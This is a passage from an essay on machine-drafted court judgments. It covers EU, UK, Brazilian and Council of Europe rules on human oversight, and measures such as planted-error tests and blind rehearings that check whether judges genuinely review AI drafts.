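Data protection law deals more directly with whether the person who signed the decision influenced it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, a law with safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, describes the article's right to human intervention as a review after the decision, and argues that it does not cover software that only assists a judge.

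The word "solely" makes the rule easy to evade. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024), Vos passed on a warning from Marc Clément, a presiding judge at the administrative tribunal in Lyon, who thinks officials can get round it by having a machine do the calculation and "advise" a person what to decide.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023 with its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, applicants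 might never get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to provide one and the bank might be unable to.

If judges sign nearly every draft, a litigant could argue that the draft is the decision. Carnat already treats AI in courtrooms as a form of automated decision-making. But a high approval rate alone should not settle the point, and a court that runs its own software leaves less of a gap in protection than a bank that buys a score from another company. Even if the argument succeeded, the main remedy in Article 22 is human intervention, which helps only if the second person examines the case more closely than the first. The litigant would also have to persuade a court, because data protection regulators cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

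The UK has replaced Article 22 with looser rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A judge who hears an appeal was not involved in taking the original decision, so that decision is still solely automated. The Act permits most such decisions, with stricter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. A later human review can therefore help make a machine's decision lawful under UK data protection law, even if Article 6 requires more.

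The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gives more detail in *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), which predates the Act. Under this guidance, reviewers should consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and should have the authority to reject the machine's recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This test would suit Mrs Pell much better than *Kraska*, because the organisation would have to produce evidence that somebody had checked the output. But the guidance is not law, and the regulator cannot enforce it against a judge.

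### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

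Vos points out that Article 14 does not stop machines from advising judges. The Act's introductory text, which is not binding in itself, adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

Making judges aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since research suggests that training and instructions do not prevent it. A court could put a warning on every draft decision and still leave the judge too little time to check the draft. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time to review each decision, but the Act sets no minimum.

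Some court software may also fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A tool that summarises evidence might be exempt, even though an error in its summary, such as placing the inspector on the wrong road, could decide Mrs Pell's case.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July, has postponed them. The new date for court software is 2 December 2027. A court that installs a drafting tool in late 2026 therefore has more than a year before Article 14 applies.

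### The Council of Europe's guidelines

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, takes a stricter position in non-binding guidelines that its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted in December 2025. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) call for effective access to a human judge at all times. They would confine generative AI to assisting judges and prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions. A human appeal would therefore not make a machine-issued judgment acceptable. The guidelines contain no exception for parties who consent, so they would not allow Vos's proposal either.

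They do allow AI to propose drafts in highly standardised cases with settled precedents. They suggest trying AI out first in procedures such as payment orders and small claims, where all the evidence is in documents. Mrs Pell's claim would be a natural candidate. The judge would have to review the draft thoroughly and would remain solely responsible for the decision.

Several of the guidelines are meant to keep that review independent. Under them, judges may refuse to receive AI suggestions and, unlike judges in some Chinese courts, should not have to justify departing from them. Designers should not make the software as persuasive as possible. Parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI helped to produce, even if the judge edited the draft, as judges in Los Angeles are required to do.

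CEPEJ also wants courts to train judges to avoid what it calls the "bubble effect", in which a judge is so impressed by the software that they stop consulting the original documents. In its October 2025 survey, 46% of 33 respondents confirmed that courts used generative AI, mostly for summaries and editing. None mentioned using it to estimate case outcomes.

Under the guidelines, courts should document their use of AI in decisions, but a judge who accepts a draft need not record which documents he or she opened. A litigant who suspects that nobody read the inspector's log would learn that software had helped with the judgment, but not whether the judge had read the log.

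## Ways to keep the review independent

Even where the law requires only a judge's signature, a court can change the order in which judges read the documents, test whether they notice errors and keep better records. Most of these measures use up some of the time the software saves. No known trial has tested any of them on judges who review draft judgments, so the evidence comes mainly from other kinds of work.

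### Deciding before reading the draft

A court's software could hide the draft until the judge has entered an outcome and the main reasons for it. Mrs Pell's judge would read her claim, the city's defence and the inspector's log, record a view, and only then see the program's draft. If the draft differed from the judge's view, the judge would go back to the file.

Having judges reach their own view before they see the machine's decision should reduce anchoring, since wrong verdicts did more harm in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues when participants saw them first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a similar idea in *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps for meals with an AI advising them. Participants who had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who saw it immediately with an explanation.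 But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and judges may not like them either.

The recorded views would also show how often judges change their minds after seeing the software's draft, which an approval rate hides. Suppose a judge's first view differs from the draft in 80 of 1,000 cases, and the judge then adopts the draft in 76 of them. An ordinary log would show only the four rejections, while the recorded views would reveal the 76 changes of mind, which another judge could examine. In some of those cases the software will have corrected the judge's mistake, and in others the judge will have deferred to a wrong answer.

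The drawback is that the judge has to read the file, so the software saves only the time spent writing the decision. A judge in a hurry can also skim the claim, type "dismissed" and open the draft.

Brazil's rules give courts a reason to have judges decide before software drafts the text. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), issued by the council that oversees the country's courts, treats drafting software as low-risk if it works from the judge's instructions and the judge supervises and finalises the text. Software that itself concludes how the law applies to the facts is high-risk and requires regular audits and a published impact assessment. Courts can avoid much of that work if their judges decide first.

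### Giving reasons for agreeing

Requiring judges to give a reason when they agree with a draft would narrow the gap in effort between signing it and rejecting it. The reason would have to concern the evidence, because writing "I agree with the draft" takes no thought. A form could include a field for the document that proves the deciding fact, and Mrs Pell's judge would then have to open the log to fill it in.

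Accountability reduced errors in experiments by Skitka and her colleagues. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. It works best when people know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know and who cares about how they reached the answer. A judge who knows that the court's managers want quick approvals will probably write reasons that suit the managers, so someone outside that management should read a sample of the reasons.

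If judges spent two minutes per case writing why they agreed with the software, 1,000 cases would take about 33 hours of writing. Judges would soon develop stock phrases, and some would ask a chatbot to write the explanation for them.

Asking judges to explain why they disagree with a machine's draft requires more care, because the Council of Europe's guidelines treat generative AI output as never binding. A court can follow the guidelines by asking for the same short explanation of every outcome, with no mention of the draft.

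### Planting errors

Airports have long tested screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the weapon was not there. The audit with 50 planted drafts would measure a court's detection rate in much the same way.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a judgment is a different task, but a judge whose software is wrong once in 500 cases is also looking for something rare. A planted error every few days would mean the judge came across errors more often.

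Fifty test drafts give only a rough measurement. If the judges catch all 50, their true detection rate is probably above 94%. If they catch ten, it could be from about 10% to 34%. This is precise enough to distinguish a careful court from a hurried one, but to assess individual judges, the court would need to give each of them 50 test drafts.

Planting errors in live cases is hard to justify. Suppose an auditor rewrites the draft in a real claim so that the claimant loses, and the judge signs it. Somebody has to stop the judgment before it reaches the claimant. If that step fails, the court has deliberately issued a false judgment. Even if the judgment is stopped, the judge has read a persuasive argument against the claimant, so another judge should take over, and the claimant waits longer. The claimant hasn't agreed to any of this. A test run by a ministry would also endanger judicial independence,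 because the government would be secretly giving judges false documents.

Testing judges with closed files avoids most of these problems, and nobody's claim depends on the result. The auditor takes finished cases with a well-established outcome, changes the names and dates, adds an error such as a log for the wrong road, and puts them in the judges' ordinary queue. The judges know that the queue contains test files but not which ones.

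Judges may recognise some of the test files, perhaps because no lawyer ever telephones about them, and take more care than usual, which would make the measured detection rate too high. This is a real weakness, but an inflated detection rate does much less damage than a false judgment. The files also take time, about 17 hours for 50 files at 20 minutes each.

### Rehearing 300 cases blind

A court also needs to know how many wrong decisions it has already issued. It could draw 300 decisions at random from all those its judges approved in a year, including the ones nobody appealed. Other judges would decide the same cases from the original documents, without seeing the draft or the judgment.

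If none of the 300 cases comes out differently, the true rate of difference is probably below about 1%, by the same calculation as for Prometea's 33 approvals. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no differences would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit. One different outcome among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a difference.

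A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 different outcomes in every 10,000 decisions. The sample can also miss a fault that affects few people. If the mix-up over Mill Lane affects 20 of those 10,000 decisions, the sample has a little under a 50% chance of including any of them. Courts should therefore look separately at types of case where they suspect a fault.

Perfect agreement would be surprising in contested cases, because judges disagree even when no machine is involved. In *A Survey of Judges' Responses to Simulated Legal Cases*, Austin and Williams (1977) gave 47 judges in Virginia the same short case descriptions, and the judges often differed over both verdicts and sentences. If the new decisions in 300 difficult cases all matched the first ones, the auditor should check that the rehearing judges hadn't seen the first decisions.

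A more serious limitation is that the audit measures how often two decisions differ, not how often the first one is wrong. The rehearing judges may repeat an error because they use the same software to summarise the file. Suppose 5% of the approved decisions are wrong, and the rehearing judges make no new errors of their own:

| Share of errors the rehearing judges repeat | Rate of different outcomes | Chance that 300 cases show no difference |
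|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 22% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

If 50 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong and the judges repeat nine in ten of those errors, an audit that rehears 300 cases has a better than one in five chance of finding no errors. If the judges repeat every error, rehearing 3,000 cases would be no better than rehearing 300.

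The rehearing judges should therefore work without AI, and some should come from another court with different habits. They will still be limited to what is in the file. If the city filed only a typed note that its inspector had visited Mill Lane, the judges couldn't tell which Mill Lane it was. An auditor could check a few of the cases beyond the file, for example by phoning the inspector.

At two hours a case, 300 rehearings take 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of one judge's time. That is a small burden for a court that issues 50,000 decisions a year but a heavy one for a court that issues 2,000. The court must also be prepared to reopen any wrong decision it finds and search for others with the same cause. Otherwise it will repeat the mistake of Australia's welfare department, which did not apply the tribunal rulings against Robodebt to other cases.

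### Fresh review and smaller caseloads

Parliament or the courts could allow appeal judges to review the findings in machine-drafted judgments afresh, without having to defer to them. Deference could remain where the original judge had recorded a view before opening the draft.

German courts already give a payment order no weight once someone objects, but this doesn't show how many errors fresh review would correct after a contested judgment. In the earlier example with 1,000 decisions, fresh review left four fewer wrong decisions than deference did. That is a modest gain, and judges would need 250 hours to hear 125 appeals at two hours each. Judges would also have a reason to hide their use of AI, since admitting it would expose their findings to a fuller appeal, so the rule would need reliable records of that use.

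Limiting caseloads gives judges more time to review each draft. If each judge can properly check 120 drafts a week, as in the earlier example, a court with 1,000 drafts a week needs nine judges. Huang's study of American appeal courts suggests that judges examine cases less closely when they have more of them. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act requires the software's provider to make people aware of automation bias, although working conditions also contribute to it. The provider can add a warning to the screen, but it can't reduce caseloads by hiring more judges.

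Briggs cites a study in which Brazilian judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day. That leaves about 53 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, if they do nothing else. The Brazilian resolution doesn't limit how many drafts a judge may approve, so judges who use drafting software could spend much less time on each decision without breaking any rule.

Limiting the number of cases each judge reviews makes the court's queue grow unless it hires more judges. Under a fixed limit, a parking dispute also counts the same as a building dispute, so a minimum review time for each type of case would probably work better.

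### Telling the parties, and keeping the draft

Telling the parties that a court used software gives the losing side a reason to look for mistakes. If Mrs Pell knew that a program had summarised the evidence, she might ask for the log. This is a plausible way to catch errors, since litigants found the invented cases in Georgia and the false quotations in Mississippi, though anyone could see those errors in the text. A label alone is little use to someone without a lawyer. It may also encourage hopeless appeals against sound judgments by parties who attack the software because they dislike the result.

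In Brazil, article 19 of the resolution requires the court's internal system to automatically register any use of generative AI to help write a decision, for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. The judge chooses whether to mention that use in the judgment, so the parties may not learn of it. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça says its general approach is meant to let the public know about AI use without harming the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions.

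That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves Brazilian litigants dependent on the judge's choice. They get some indirect protection because the bar association and public defenders can see audit and monitoring reports. These bodies can also ask the national AI committee to consider an audit if there are signs that a system has violated fundamental rights.

The register would help an auditor count AI-assisted judgments, but it might not show whether or how judges changed the drafts. High-risk systems must record how much human supervision contributed to their results and, where technically possible, keep automatic logs. But no article requires a court to keep the draft or the judge's changes, and software that courts buy may have to include an option to delete the prompt history, which would protect privacy but remove evidence.

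The Philippine Supreme Court's framework on AI goes further. According to the law firm Cruz Marcelo, disclosure in "appropriate instances" must name the tool and its version, state the purpose and extent of its use, and confirm that the AI's output has been preserved for possible review. With this record, a court could compare the draft of Mrs Pell's judgment with the signed version. If only a comma had changed, that would not prove that the judge had failed to read the log, but it would give an auditor a reason to examine the case.

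Judges can fairly object that nobody keeps their clerks' drafts, and that a judge must be free to change an opinion in private. A sealed record might meet these objections while still allowing the review to be checked. Auditors could read it under a duty of confidentiality, and an appeal court could open it when a party had shown a serious reason to doubt the review. Storing the record would cost little, but paying the auditors would add to the expense.

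Disclosure also matters within a judge's office, because the two American federal judges who withdrew rulings blamed their staff's use of chatbots. Guidelines from the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia (2026) say that judges should tell their staff how to use AI and how much of that use to disclose. They also say that a summary is no substitute for reading the evidence.

### The English position statement

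The judiciary of England and Wales relies more on controlling which tools judges may use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October, guides senior judges and officials as they adopt AI. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, with data held in the UK and web access switched off.

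The Brazilian resolution allows a court-run program to propose how the law applies to the facts, if the court audits the program and a judge reviews the result. The main difference in England is that the ban on displacing a judge's reasoning seems to leave less room for such a program. In both countries the judge is fully responsible for the decision. Under article 20 of the Brazilian resolution, this holds even when the judge uses a tool the court has approved, although Briggs told his audience that Brazilian judges bear no equivalent liability in that case.

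*Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that English pilot projects have tested how reliable AI tools are and how much human checking they need. Courts lack this kind of evidence, but the results do not appear to have been published. The pilots covered tasks such as transcription and chronologies rather than draft judgments, so even good results would not show that judges catch a wrong outcome.

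According to the statement quoted by Legal Cheek, a central steering group is "the sole route for oversight" of AI tools. The lead AI judge chairs the group. Keeping the government out protects judicial independence, but the judiciary will then be checking its own work. Brazil's committee also consists mostly of judges, but lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have non-voting seats.

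None of the press reports on the English statement mentions a register of individual uses or a duty to tell the parties. Witnesses may soon face stricter rules than judges. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, wants witnesses of fact to certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. The council's terms of reference excluded judges.

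### Green's case for proof before adoption

Ben Green would regard much of this as the wrong place to start. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight they require, and that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can defend bad software by pointing to the human who checks it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

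A rule that every AI output must be "reviewed, verified and approved", as in the English statement, is open to this criticism because it makes the judge accountable without showing that the judge can review the output effectively. Some of the safeguards above could have the same effect. A court might add a disclosure label and a box for reasons, then announce that its review is independent without ever checking whether judges catch errors.

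Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that kind of decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. Under this proposal, a court would have to show that its judges catch wrong drafts before it used machine drafts in real cases. It could gather that evidence through planted errors and blind rehearings, which can reveal failures of review that a judge's signature would not.

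His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is a little too general. About 10% of the judges in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues improved on the algorithm, so oversight can work with the right people. But a court that doesn't know whether its judges are among them has no basis for reassuring litigants, which supports his demand for proof.

The best reply to Green is that a court without software may be failing people too. Briggs predicts a flood of chatbot-drafted claims, and argues that they will improve access to justice only if courts can decide them within a reasonable time. A decade ago, English civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic and has not returned. He doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more judges. In his May 2026 *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos predicted that AI will deliver justice more quickly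 and at more proportionate cost.

Suppose 1,000 people bring claims. Judges working without AI decide 600 of the claims within two years and get 18 wrong, while 400 people are still waiting. With software and hurried review, the court decides all 1,000 and gets 80 wrong. Green's rule would prevent 62 wrong decisions but leave 400 people without any decision. Some of them will give up, run out of money or lose touch with their witnesses, and they cannot appeal without a judgment.

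This reply shows that delay belongs in the comparison, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. A court can test its software and its judges on closed files while it continues to hear real cases, and the 600 hours for a blind rehearing are few compared with the time a large court hopes to save. If the software proves unreliable, a court that skipped the test would have saved time only by giving some of those 400 people the wrong answer sooner. The decision is harder for a court that tests honestly, finds that its judges miss half the errors, and still has 400 people in the queue. It could let those people choose between waiting and accepting the software's decision, as long as it told them what the test had found.
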